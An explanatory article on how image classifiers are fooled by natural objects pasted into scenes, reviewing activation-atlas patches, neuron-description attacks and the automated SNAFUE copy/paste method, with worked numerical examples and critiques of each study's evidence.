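# How new combinations of natural objects fool neural networks

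## Adversarial examples and recombined scenes

A neural network that labels an ordinary photograph "grey whale" can switch its answer to "great white shark" when someone pastes a small, ordinary picture of a baseball into the photograph.

Shan Carter, then a software engineer at Google, and four colleagues published this example in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). In this and similar failures, a model that recognises objects errs because the scene is a *recombination*, meaning that it shows ordinary, unaltered objects in a combination, position or setting that is rare or absent in the training data. Researchers know far more about failures caused by tiny changes to an image's pixels. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) places "novel combinations of natural objects" outside the conventional study of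 robustness.

### From pixels to a label

The network in the whale example, InceptionV1, is an *image classifier*, which takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its list has 1,000 labels because its makers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels such as "snorkel", "frying pan" and "baseball".

A classifier receives a colour picture as a row of numbers, three for each pixel and usually between 0 and 1, which pass through a stack of layers. InceptionV1 has about ten layers, each with hundreds of units, as Carter (2019) explains in a shorter post of the same title. Each unit responds to some kinds of image patch more than to others. A *feature* is the pattern that a unit, or a direction across several units, responds to. Features in the early layers are simple, such as a texture or a high-contrast vertical line. Those in the middle layers correspond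 to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves or water, and those in the last layers correspond closely to the classes themselves.

The class "fireboat" shows how features add up. Midway through the network, Carter and colleagues found three clusters of features that count towards it: windows, a crane and water. The windows on their own count even more strongly towards "streetcar", and the background of water or buildings helps separate the two classes. At the last layer, the score for each class is a linear function of the features, so every feature that is present raises or lowers every score.

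These raw scores are *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. In an invented example, a photograph of a whale has a logit of 6 for "grey whale", 5 for "great white shark" and 1 for "baseball", with every other class negligible. The probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A new object in the corner then adds 2 to the shark's logit and 3 to the baseball's. "Great white shark" rises to 71% and "grey whale" drops to 26%, although the logit for "grey whale" has not changed. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the output also cannot show that the picture contains two things.

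An *object detector* draws a box around each object and names what is in the box, so it can name both the whale and the baseball. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers because an attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes. However, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, transplanted objects into photographs and found that the added object could change the names a detector gave to other things in the scene.

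A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and either answers in text or measures how well an image and a caption match. Some detectors use part of this design and take a written description of what to look for. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested one of them, Grounding DINO, on road scenes with inserted objects. Whether the detector missed an object seemed to depend more on where the object was than on what it was, so the definition of a recombination includes position.

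### Small changes to pixels

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress that what matters under this definition is that an adversary supplied the input. The input need not be a slightly altered copy of another one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) corrects the common misunderstanding that people must also fail to notice the change.

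Most research nevertheless uses a narrower version, the *pixel perturbation*. Take an image x with the correct label y, and look for the change d that does the most damage while staying small:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The term ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) approach this problem with repeated small steps. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to increase the loss. At each step, the attacker moves all the values slightly in those directions and, if the total change exceeds the limit, pulls it back within the limit.

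How small a change is depends on how one measures it. The usual measures come from a family called *Lp norms*, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any single value. Every pixel may change, but none by more than the limit.
- **L2** is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, the ordinary straight-line distance. It can stay small when many pixels each change slightly.
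- **L0** is the number of pixels that change at all, however much each one changes.

Carlini and Wagner made one ImageNet classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of about 0.004 where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

Pasting a baseball into a picture is a much larger change than a slight perturbation of every pixel, when measured by L-infinity or L2. In a picture 224 pixels square, a perturbation that shifts every value by 0.03 has an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 12. A baseball that fills a square of 50 by 50 pixels and shifts the values there by 0.5 has an L-infinity size of 0.5 and an L2 size of about 43. The baseball is smaller only in L0, because it changes 2,500 pixels while the perturbation changes all 50,176.

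The limit on d also lets researchers keep the original image's label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that researchers assume a small enough change doesn't change the true class. Nobody then has to look at the new image to check its label, as someone must with a recombination.

A limit of this kind is one part of a *threat model*, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may accept any error, or may need one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. An attack that needs a particular answer is called *targeted*. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the model (a *white-box* attack) to little more than the answers it returns (a *black-box* attack). Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of allowed changes, from those nobody could detect to complete freedom. Someone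 who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter falls between these extremes, since they can crop the video or film it off a television screen as long as customers can still follow the fight.

The baseball example fits this scheme. The attackers wanted the label "great white shark" specifically, they had studied the inside of the network, and they could add one natural picture while leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged.

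### Five versions of one photograph

Recombinations are easy to confuse with other images that cause trouble for classifiers. The table starts from the same whale photograph each time.

| Version | What the picture shows | Where the change comes from | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | The whale, with pixel values shifted too slightly to notice | A search over small changes to the whole image | Grey whale |
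| Adversarial patch | The whale, with a strange, vivid sticker in one corner | A search over the pixels of the sticker | Grey whale |
| Corrupted image | The whale through fog, blur or electronic noise | Weather, optics or a fault, or a program that imitates them | Grey whale |
| Unknown kind of object | The same sea, with an animal from none of the 1,000 classes | The world has more kinds of thing than the list | Nothing on the list |
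| Recombination | The whale, with a baseball beside it | Chance, or somebody's choice of objects | Grey whale or baseball |

Adversarial patches are the adversarial examples most similar to recombined scenes, because both put something foreign in plain view. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a patch on random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to raise the average probability of a chosen class. The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. A classifier gave "banana" a probability of 97% for a banana on a table, but gave "toaster" 99% once the sticker lay next to the banana.

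As a control, they also pasted a photograph of a real toaster in the same way, and it did relatively poorly. Casper and colleagues found a similar result on another network, where pasted pictures of the target class produced an average probability for that class of only 0.0024. The patch therefore works because of its optimised pattern, and one cannot assume that a natural object will work as well.

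In a *copy/paste attack*, the attacker pastes one natural image into another so that a model gives a wrong answer. The attacker may choose the object but not redraw it, so Casper and colleagues call these attacks more restricted than patch attacks. They find them particularly interesting because they suggest combinations of real objects that could cause the same error in front of a camera. A generated picture that resembles a traffic light is still a patch if its details were tuned to fool the network.

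Corruptions degrade an image without changing which objects it shows. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the standard test set, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity. Recombined scenes put objects together in new ways, and the image can still be sharp and well lit.

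An unknown kind of object is a problem because the model's list of labels doesn't include it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish *semantic shift*, where test images come from new categories, from *covariate shift*, where the images change but the relation between image and label does not. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift and says a model should make no prediction when the class is new. The whale with the baseball also seems to be covariate shift, because both objects are on ImageNet's list and only their combination is new. A check for unfamiliar kinds of object might well miss it.

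### What counts as an error

A classifier gives only one answer for a recombined image, which contains at least two objects. ImageNet has long had this problem because it assigns each image a single label, although many of the images show several equally prominent objects, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out. The most thorough relabeling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), found more than one valid label for 33.3% of images, while earlier efforts had found between 11.0% and 21.6%. Scoring every answer that differs from the original label as a mistake will therefore count many correct answers as wrong.

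It is fairer to count a classifier's answer as an error only if it names something that an attentive person would not find in the scene. For the picture of the whale and the baseball, "grey whale" is right, "baseball" is defensible and "great white shark" is wrong. Carter and colleagues got "great white shark" with a small baseball, and the top answer became "baseball" as they enlarged it, so only the first result is a failure of recognition.

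The rule also differs from the usual way of scoring a targeted attack. If someone pastes in a photograph of a toaster and the classifier answers "toaster", the usual scoring counts the attack as a success even though the answer is true.

Deciding whether a network has been fooled requires human judgement of what the image shows. Casper and colleagues count an attack as successful when the network's answer differs from that of an "oracle", for instance a person. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a stricter standard for a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. Several people label each image, and the organisers discard it unless all of them agree that it obviously shows one or the other. That is probably too strict for crowded scenes in general, but sensible for doubtful ones. A pasted object can also hide the original, and if a whale is no longer visible,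 a classifier's failure to identify it should not count as an error.

Detectors should be scored more strictly because their task is to report everything. A missing box, a wrong name and a box around nothing are all errors. For a vision-language model, the scoring depends on the question. If a picture contains a whale and other objects but no shark, "A whale" is an acceptable answer to "What animal is this?" but an incomplete answer to "List everything in the picture". Mentioning a shark is wrong in both cases.

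### Failures by search and failures by chance

"Recombination" describes what is in a picture, whether or not anyone designed it to fool a network. An adversarial example is designed to do so, and a copy/paste attack is both. If baseballs accidentally spilled next to a stranded whale and a network labelled a photo of the scene as a shark, the photo would be a recombination that caused an error, but it would not be an adversarial example because nobody designed it.

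Deliberately searching for failures finds ones that ordinary testing would almost never expose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A search can also be used to diagnose a network's faults, with a program picking the objects, as in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). But a successful search is little evidence of how often the failure would occur on its own.

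Measuring how well a system will perform in use requires an average over the scenes it will actually meet. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as such an average, ideally weighted by how common each corruption is in the world, and they approximate it with their 15 types. Recombinations are much harder to average over, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes alone make 499,500 possible pairs, without counting changes in position, size or setting.

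## A baseball pasted on a grey whale: patches designed by hand

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues found the baseball by examining InceptionV1's features rather than by searching through pairs of objects. They looked for a feature that two very different things activate, chose an everyday object that should activate it, and pasted that object into a photograph to see how the network would classify the image.

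### A map of one layer

Their tool, the *activation atlas*, is a map of the patterns that occur in one layer of the network. InceptionV1 applies the same units to every patch of a picture. At each position in a layer it therefore produces a list of numbers, one for each unit, recording how strongly that unit responds there. Such a list is an *activation vector*, and it can have 512 entries. Carter and colleagues made the map in four steps:

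1. They ran a million random images from ImageNet's training set through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. They laid out the million vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar vectors near each other.
3. They drew a grid over the layout and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, they adjusted an image step by step until it produced a similar vector in the network. The result is a dreamlike icon of whatever the cell responds to, such as fur, leaves or windows.

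An icon shows what a pattern looks like but not what it does to the answer. For that, they estimated how much each vector h contributes to the logit of each class c:

contribution to c = sum over units of (activation of the unit) × (rate at which the logit of c rises with that unit)

This is straightforward in the last layer, where the logits are linear in the features, but only approximate in earlier layers. In a middle layer, for example, cells that show only lakes and sea contribute to "starfish" and "hippopotamus".

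### Comparing two classes

To see how the network separates two similar classes, Carter and colleagues kept only the vectors that contribute strongly to them. They arranged these vectors horizontally by the difference between their contributions to the two classes, and vertically by similarity. Patterns that favour one class end up at the sides, where a person can look for any that don't belong.

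The first comparison was between "snorkel" and "scuba diver". The snorkel side showed clear tubes, as expected. The scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, which also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise divers' air tanks. Pasting a picture of a steam locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller changed the network's classification to "scuba diver".

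Carter and colleagues call this a *multi-use feature*, one that responds to two or more unrelated things that look alike to the network. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found another, a detector that responded both to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. It contributed to the classes for all sorts of balls, and most of all to "baseball". In the shorter post of the same title, Carter notes that the same feature also appears in an atlas of the shark class alone, among the expected water and triangular fins.

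The whale photograph probably made the network easier to fool, because it shows only a fin cutting through the water. The journalist who saw it for *Wired* magazine's *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) would not guess whether it showed a whale or a shark.

The third comparison, "frying pan" with "wok", showed noodles on the wok side. Noodles don't look like a wok, so a multi-use feature does not explain this result. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. That would make it a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but does not define the label. Noodles pasted into the corner of a frying-pan photograph lowered the original score less than the other patches did. This fits the map, where the noodle icons lay nearer the middle.

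Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, two of the co-authors, report in OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* that the noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, while some patches that exploited a multi-use feature succeeded up to 93% of the time. They still found the noodles particularly interesting, because relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer resembles the errors behind unfair or biased decisions.

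### Why a bigger ball gives a different answer

The network classifies a grey whale with a baseball pasted on it as a shark, even though it has a class for baseballs. When the ball is made bigger, the network's answer changes to "baseball". Both of these odd results follow from the way the network adds up evidence, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

The last layer has 49 positions in a seven-by-seven grid, and the network averages each feature over them before computing the logits. Suppose the whale photograph starts with logits of 6 for "grey whale", 5 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball". Suppose also that each unit of the averaged stitching-and-teeth feature adds 2 to the shark's logit and 4 to the baseball's. A pasted ball activates the feature at a strength of 12 at each position it covers. A ball covering 4 positions therefore raises the average by 4 × 12 /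 49 = 0.98, and one covering 16 raises it by 3.92.

| Positions covered | Rise in the feature | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Grey whale |
| 4 | 0.98 | 6 | 7.0 | 3.9 | Great white shark |
| 16 | 3.92 | 6 | 12.8 | 15.7 | Baseball |

The ball always raises the score for "baseball" twice as much as the score for "great white shark", but the shark starts five points ahead of the baseball because of the sea and the fin. The shark overtakes the whale once the feature has risen by 0.5, and the baseball overtakes the shark only at 2.5. With these numbers, the label stays "grey whale" when the ball covers one or two positions, becomes "great white shark" at 3 to 10, and becomes "baseball" above that. Carter and colleagues saw the same order in the real network as they enlarged the ball.

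The same small ball on a lawn would not lead the network to classify the image as a shark, because a lawn does not raise the score for "shark" as the sea does. The mistake requires both the sea and the ball, so testing either one alone would miss it.

The calculation leaves out at least two effects. A real baseball also activates features for round white objects, which raise the score for "baseball" but not for the shark. "Baseball" would then become the top class at a smaller ball size, which would narrow the range of sizes that produce a shark. The ball may also cover part of the whale and lower its score, which would let the shark overtake the whale at a smaller ball size.

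### How often the patches worked

Carter and colleagues tested ten patches, including the ones above, on 1,000 images of the relevant class from ImageNet's training set. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image raised this to about 1 in 2. This modest gain is roughly what one would expect from a network that averages over positions.

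A patch might work merely by hiding part of the original object, so the researchers compared each one with a patch of random noise as a control. Noise doesn't resemble any object, though, so this sensible check cannot show whether some other sharp, well-lit object, such as an orange, would have worked nearly as well as the baseball. This matters because the target classes were closely related to the original ones. If "great white shark" is already second for many whale photographs, anything that weakens the network's response to the whale could move that class to first place. Pasting in unrelated objects at the same sizes would have been a stricter control.

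The success rate could well be higher on new photographs, however. InceptionV1 was trained on the ones used here, with their correct labels, and was probably more confident about them than it would be about new ones.

Carter and colleagues tested only one network. They report that many comparisons of classes revealed no patch of this kind, and that not every suspicious icon led to an object that worked. They also acknowledge that the optimised stickers of Brown and colleagues are far more effective and reliable. They thought a more systematic search would be a better way to find many such patches, and later researchers built one. Olah told *Wired* that saboteurs were unlikely to use the method, because they had easier and subtler ones.

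The atlas is also limited as a tool for finding recombinations because it shows only activations that occur in the sampled images and discards information about how units combine. Its makers write that atlases "don't really support us thinking about novel combinations of directions". They found the baseball because its stitching and the shark's teeth already appeared in the same place on the atlas. The atlas would have no icon for a failure that arises only when two features appear together for the first time.

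Researchers can also read too much into the icons. "With interpretability work, there's often this worry that maybe you're fooling yourself," Olah says in *Shark or Baseball?*. The patches partly address this worry. Someone who reads an icon as "teeth or stitching" is predicting what a baseball will do, and the prediction can fail. Success on 2 in 5 images is decent support for the general reading, but it does not establish that the network responds to the stitching in particular. Testing that would require pasting in a ball without stitching.

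### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The atlas depends on a person to notice something odd. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead used a program that describes each unit, or *neuron*, in words. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained on the Places365 collection to name scenes such as "corridor" or "swimming hole".

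Their descriptions are logical formulas. The program starts from scene photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with the concepts it belongs to, out of 1,105 that include objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, it marks the 0.5% of places where the neuron responds most strongly, then looks for the concept whose labelled area matches them best. The score is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The program then adds concepts to the formula with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step, up to a limit of ten concepts per formula.

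The program described one neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When it could use only one concept, it described another neuron as a bullring detector. With ten concepts, it described the same neuron as responding to sports fields in general, except football fields, and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Across all the neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099. That is a large improvement, but even the longer formulas describe the neurons only loosely, and some of what a neuron responds to may not be among the 1,105 concepts.

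Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by eye. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones, such as bookcases and fire stations.

The second figure probably understates how many neurons an attacker could use. Of the 88 "meaningful" neurons, 28 respond to concepts that have little in common except their appearance. One of these responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, apparently because all three have vertical rails. This neuron also fits Carter and colleagues' definition of a multi-use feature, and counting all 28 would bring the share to 53%. An attacker can exploit this neuron by pasting a cradle into a picture of a street, which can change the network's answer to "fire escape".

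Designing such an attack requires little more than reading the neurons' weights and formulas. The neurons feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how strongly the neuron supports that class. Mu and Andreas looked for a neuron with a large weight for a class and a formula that included something that didn't belong with that class. For example, a neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified it as "clean room".

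They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the network kept its original answer, as in the invented whale example. Otherwise, the igloo was quite reliable and the cradle less so. Washing machines on a forest path could produce "viaduct", but at some sizes and positions they produced "aqueduct" instead. They built only a handful of scenes by hand and ran no trial like Carter and colleagues' on 1,000 images, so the results show that a formula can lead to a working attack but not how often it will.

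Hernandez and colleagues replaced the formulas with ordinary phrases in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). One neuron they examined responded to dog faces and cupcakes, although their program's description left out the cupcakes. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they removed neurons step by step, starting with those whose descriptions contained the most dissimilar words. Accuracy fell substantially less than when they removed neurons at random, so the network seems to depend relatively little on its most mixed neurons.

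They also repeated Mu and Andreas's kind of attack with a neuron that responded to animals and vehicles. When a military vehicle was pasted into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian", which is ImageNet's class for amphibious vehicles. They present this as a mistake because they take "amphibian" to mean the animal, but the network had recognized the vehicle and given it a nearly correct name.

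Features of this kind also occur in CLIP, a quite different sort of model that learned from images and their captions. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found that each neuron they examined had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but those images could be a strange mix. The description of one neuron included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the folds in a bullmastiff's neck. They used such overlaps to generate pictures containing something related to the wrong class only through a shared neuron, and these pictures fooled CLIP at a significant rate.

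CLIP also makes noodle-like errors. *From What to How* (2025) reports over 220 failures in CLIP models, including spurious visual correlations. The models were less prone to these correlations than simple linear classifiers were. Larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones.

### What a shared mistake suggests about its cause

Mu and Andreas tested their altered scenes on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, three other networks trained on Places365. The igloo in the corridor fooled only the network they had designed it for. Another alteration fooled many of the networks. The neuron for water that is not blue supports "swimming hole", so they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, and the answer changed to "grotto". This alteration adds no object, but a swimming hole with bright blue water is still an ordinary thing in an unusual form.

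An error *transfers* when it carries over from one model to another. The blue water transfers, and Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the networks picked up a bias in their shared training data. If the swimming holes in Places365 mostly have green or brown water and the grottoes have blue, any network trained on those photographs will do well by relying on the colour. The igloo, by contrast, looks like an accident of one network's training.

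This guess is reasonable, but there is little evidence for or against it. The other networks may also have linked igloos with clean rooms, but given "corridor" a score too high for the igloo to overcome. A failed transfer on one scene is consistent with both explanations.

A rival explanation for successful transfer is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them must overlap and interfere with each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, in synthetic settings with controlled overlap, that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable to adversarial examples. Models that learn from similar data also develop similar patterns of interference, so the same attack can work on several of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also links superposition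 to adversarial vulnerability in an ordinary ResNet-18, but does not establish which causes which, because superposition could not be controlled there.

A shared mistake might therefore come from a misleading pattern in the training photographs, or from several networks squeezing the same concepts together in the same way. The training data plays a part in both cases, but going through the photographs and counting, for instance, how many swimming holes are blue should reveal only the first cause.

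Counting is easier with text, and Mu and Andreas also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of its neurons responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and makes the answer "contradiction" more likely. Given a first sentence saying that three women are preparing a meal in a kitchen, the network correctly answered that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the network classified it as a contradiction. In the 570,000 sentence pairs used to train the network, "nobody" is one of the two words most strongly associated with contradictions.

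## Automated search for objects that fool an image classifier

People found the baseball, igloo and cradle examples by studying the network and thinking of objects to try. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and several groups of co-authors have automated most of this work. Their program generates a picture that fools the network, then searches for real photographs that the network represents in much the same way.

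### Searching inside an image generator

A patch optimised pixel by pixel often resembles textured noise, which gives a person few ideas about which real objects would fool the classifier. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and colleagues therefore optimise the intermediate values, or *latents*, of BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture through a stack of layers. The latents control features such as shape, colour and texture, so changing them keeps the results closer to recognisable things than changing individual pixels does.

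The program looks for a change to the latents, δ, that produces an effective patch:

minimise over δ: the average over x, t and l of [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

A is the finished image, which is a photograph x with the generated patch at position l, after a distortion t such as a blur or a rotation. C is the classifier, and L is small when C gives the target class a high probability. R is a penalty, which in the basic version discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Averaging over many photographs, distortions and positions keeps the search from settling on a patch that works only with a particular one.

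A patch can succeed in an uninteresting way, because the easiest method of turning a bee into a fly may be to draw a fly. Casper and colleagues discourage this with three optional "disguise" terms:

R = λ₁ × TV + λ₂ × F + λ₃ × H − λ₄ × L′

- **TV** is the basic penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.
- **F** grows as the patch looks more artificial to BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones.
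- **H** is the entropy of a second classifier's probabilities for the patch on its own. It is low when that classifier settles firmly on one class.
- **L′** is the second classifier's loss for the target class. The minus sign means that the search is rewarded for patches that don't look like the target.

The λs set the weight of each term. The researchers don't specify which other class the patch should resemble, so the optimisation determines it.

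The researchers compared seven versions of the method on a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the network did not assign to the target class when the patches were shown alone. The version that worked directly on pixels was the least effective at raising the target's probability. They then printed the best ten of 100 disguised patches and photographed each one beside nine everyday objects. The network gave the target class an average probability of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the printed patches varied widely in effectiveness.

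The disguises are also imperfect. One patch designed to make the network classify images as "pufferfish" shows a crane, and the network classifies the patch as a crane when it fills the whole image. But its colours and pattern also resemble a pufferfish, and Casper and colleagues suspect that these dominate once the patch shrinks and the crane's finer details disappear. A person who inspects the patch at full size could easily misunderstand why it fools the network.

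### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Even a patch with clear content might fool the network because of some hidden pattern. To test this, Casper and colleagues tried to replace generated patches with real objects. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they guessed that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture that the network had labelled "bee" with a probability of 55%. The network then labelled the picture "fly" with a probability of 97%. By the same method, they found that adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one.

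The traffic light seems to fool the classifier only in combination with the bee. When the researchers optimised patches to make the classifier label traffic lights as flies, the patches looked different. They also generated images that activate the "fly" class as strongly as possible, and these contained little that resembled a traffic light. Searching only for features of the target class could therefore miss this combination, just as testing baseballs on lawns would miss the shark misclassification.

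These examples show that the method can lead to a real object, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. The researchers picked the motifs by eye and allowed themselves ten natural images for most attacks. They then displayed the six of 50 photographs in which the target's probability rose most. They also left out the disguise terms at this stage, and they report that adding requirements generally weakens attacks.

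### Matching synthetic patches to real photographs

Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell removed the guesswork in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method is called SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a network produces for an image at some layer, in this case the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet18. For a given source class (what the photograph shows) and target class (the wrong answer wanted), SNAFUE works as follows:

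1. It optimises 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and keeps the ten most effective.
2. It computes the embeddings of these ten patches and of 265,457 natural images.
3. It measures the cosine similarity of each natural embedding u to each synthetic one v, which is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The value is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. Features that vary widely among the ten synthetic patches count for less.
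4. It takes the 300 natural images most similar to any synthetic patch, after discarding those for which the network ranks the target class in its top ten.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The natural images come from ImageNet's validation set, the similar TinyImageNet, and collections of labelled surfaces, objects and textures. (The paper's figures for the separate collections add up to only 245,457, so one of its numbers is probably wrong.)

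The embeddings reduce the computation needed. Pasting every natural image into all 50 photographs would take about 13 million trials for each pair of classes. SNAFUE uses 15,000 trials to test the 300 candidates and about 61,000 insertions to optimise the synthetic patches. It computes the embeddings of the natural images only once and reuses them for every pair of classes.

Screening more natural images produced better patches, but making 64 synthetic patches rather than four hardly helped. The method can therefore use just a few synthetic patches, which saves compute. The result also suggests that the synthetic patches tend to be similar, so the search may miss other weaknesses between the same two classes.

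A person still has to work out what the ten images have in common. The researchers tried to automate this too by captioning each image with one model and asking an early version of ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summary was right for sets of cats and young children, but ChatGPT found no clear common theme in a set of images with parallel lines.

### How often the natural patches worked

SNAFUE's makers first tested whether it could reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, including the baseball on the whale. It found patches that worked for all nine. In most cases, these showed objects similar to the ones people had chosen, along with some that nobody had thought of.

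In the larger test, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. They used ten patches for each of the 5,000 pairs, or 50,000 in total. In a second test, they examined whether SNAFUE could make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, and they wanted to study how a vehicle might fail to recognise a pedestrian.

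The table shows the share of patches that made the network predict the target class in at least half of the source photographs, after subtracting the rate at which it predicted that class without the patch.

| Test | Patches | Worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all patches | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, best patch for each pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Control: pieces cut from photographs of the target class | Same screening ratio | 10.4% |
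| Clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

The paper prints 19.5% for the second row, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3%.

The most informative result here is the control, in which pieces of actual target objects, after equally strict screening, worked about one and a half times as often as SNAFUE's patches. Naming an object that is really in the picture is hardly an error, whereas SNAFUE is supposed to find *other* objects that have the same effect. Given that difference, reaching about two-thirds of the control's success rate is impressive.

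Some of SNAFUE's successes are less surprising than they look, though. In one attack, it got the classifier to mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants by pasting in pictures of African elephants, which the filter in step 4 had failed to remove. The patches also cover about 15% of the picture, so, as with the baseball, hiding part of the original object might sometimes be enough to fool the classifier. Comparing these patches with natural images picked at random and screened just as strictly would show how much the embeddings contribute.

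The patches may also do somewhat worse on new photographs. ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 images per class, so the search apparently used the same photographs to choose the best patches and to score them.

The paper also reports higher success rates by a weaker measure, which counts a patch as successful if it fooled the network on at least one of 50 photographs. By this measure, at least one natural patch succeeded for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs. Between clothing and traffic objects, 54% of the patches succeeded, and SNAFUE found a successful patch for 87 of the 100 pairs. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 1.5% chance per photograph would be enough for 54% of patches to succeed at least once. A few unusual photographs that are easy to misclassify could also account for many of the successes.

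An attacker who can choose the photograph and will accept a closely related wrong answer has a good chance of finding an object that works, but one who needs an object that reliably makes the network classify any sweatshirt as a traffic light will almost certainly fail with this method. The network can make such mistakes, since synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the clothing photographs. The experiment can't show whether natural objects rarely contain the necessary patterns or SNAFUE is bad at finding the ones that do.

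The results are even less informative about accidents. SNAFUE keeps ten images out of more than a quarter of a million, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary object would fool the classifier. On the other hand, it counts only one particular wrong answer as a success. It would be dangerous for a vehicle to mistake a pedestrian for anything harmless, and the clothing test would miss most such errors.

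### Cats in cartons and birds that look like whales

The SNAFUE paper sorts the weaknesses it found into two types. The first comes from bias in the training data. Pasting a cat onto an envelope makes the network label the image a carton, and pasting young children onto a tandem bicycle makes it label the image a tricycle. Cats like to sit in boxes and small children ride tricycles, so a network that uses these cues is probably doing what its training rewarded.

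The second type comes from how a particular network represents images. Black and white birds produce the label "killer whale", parallel lines produce "spatula", and red or orange cars produce "fiddler crab". Birds presumably don't often appear with killer whales in the training photographs, so the first example looks like another multi-use feature.

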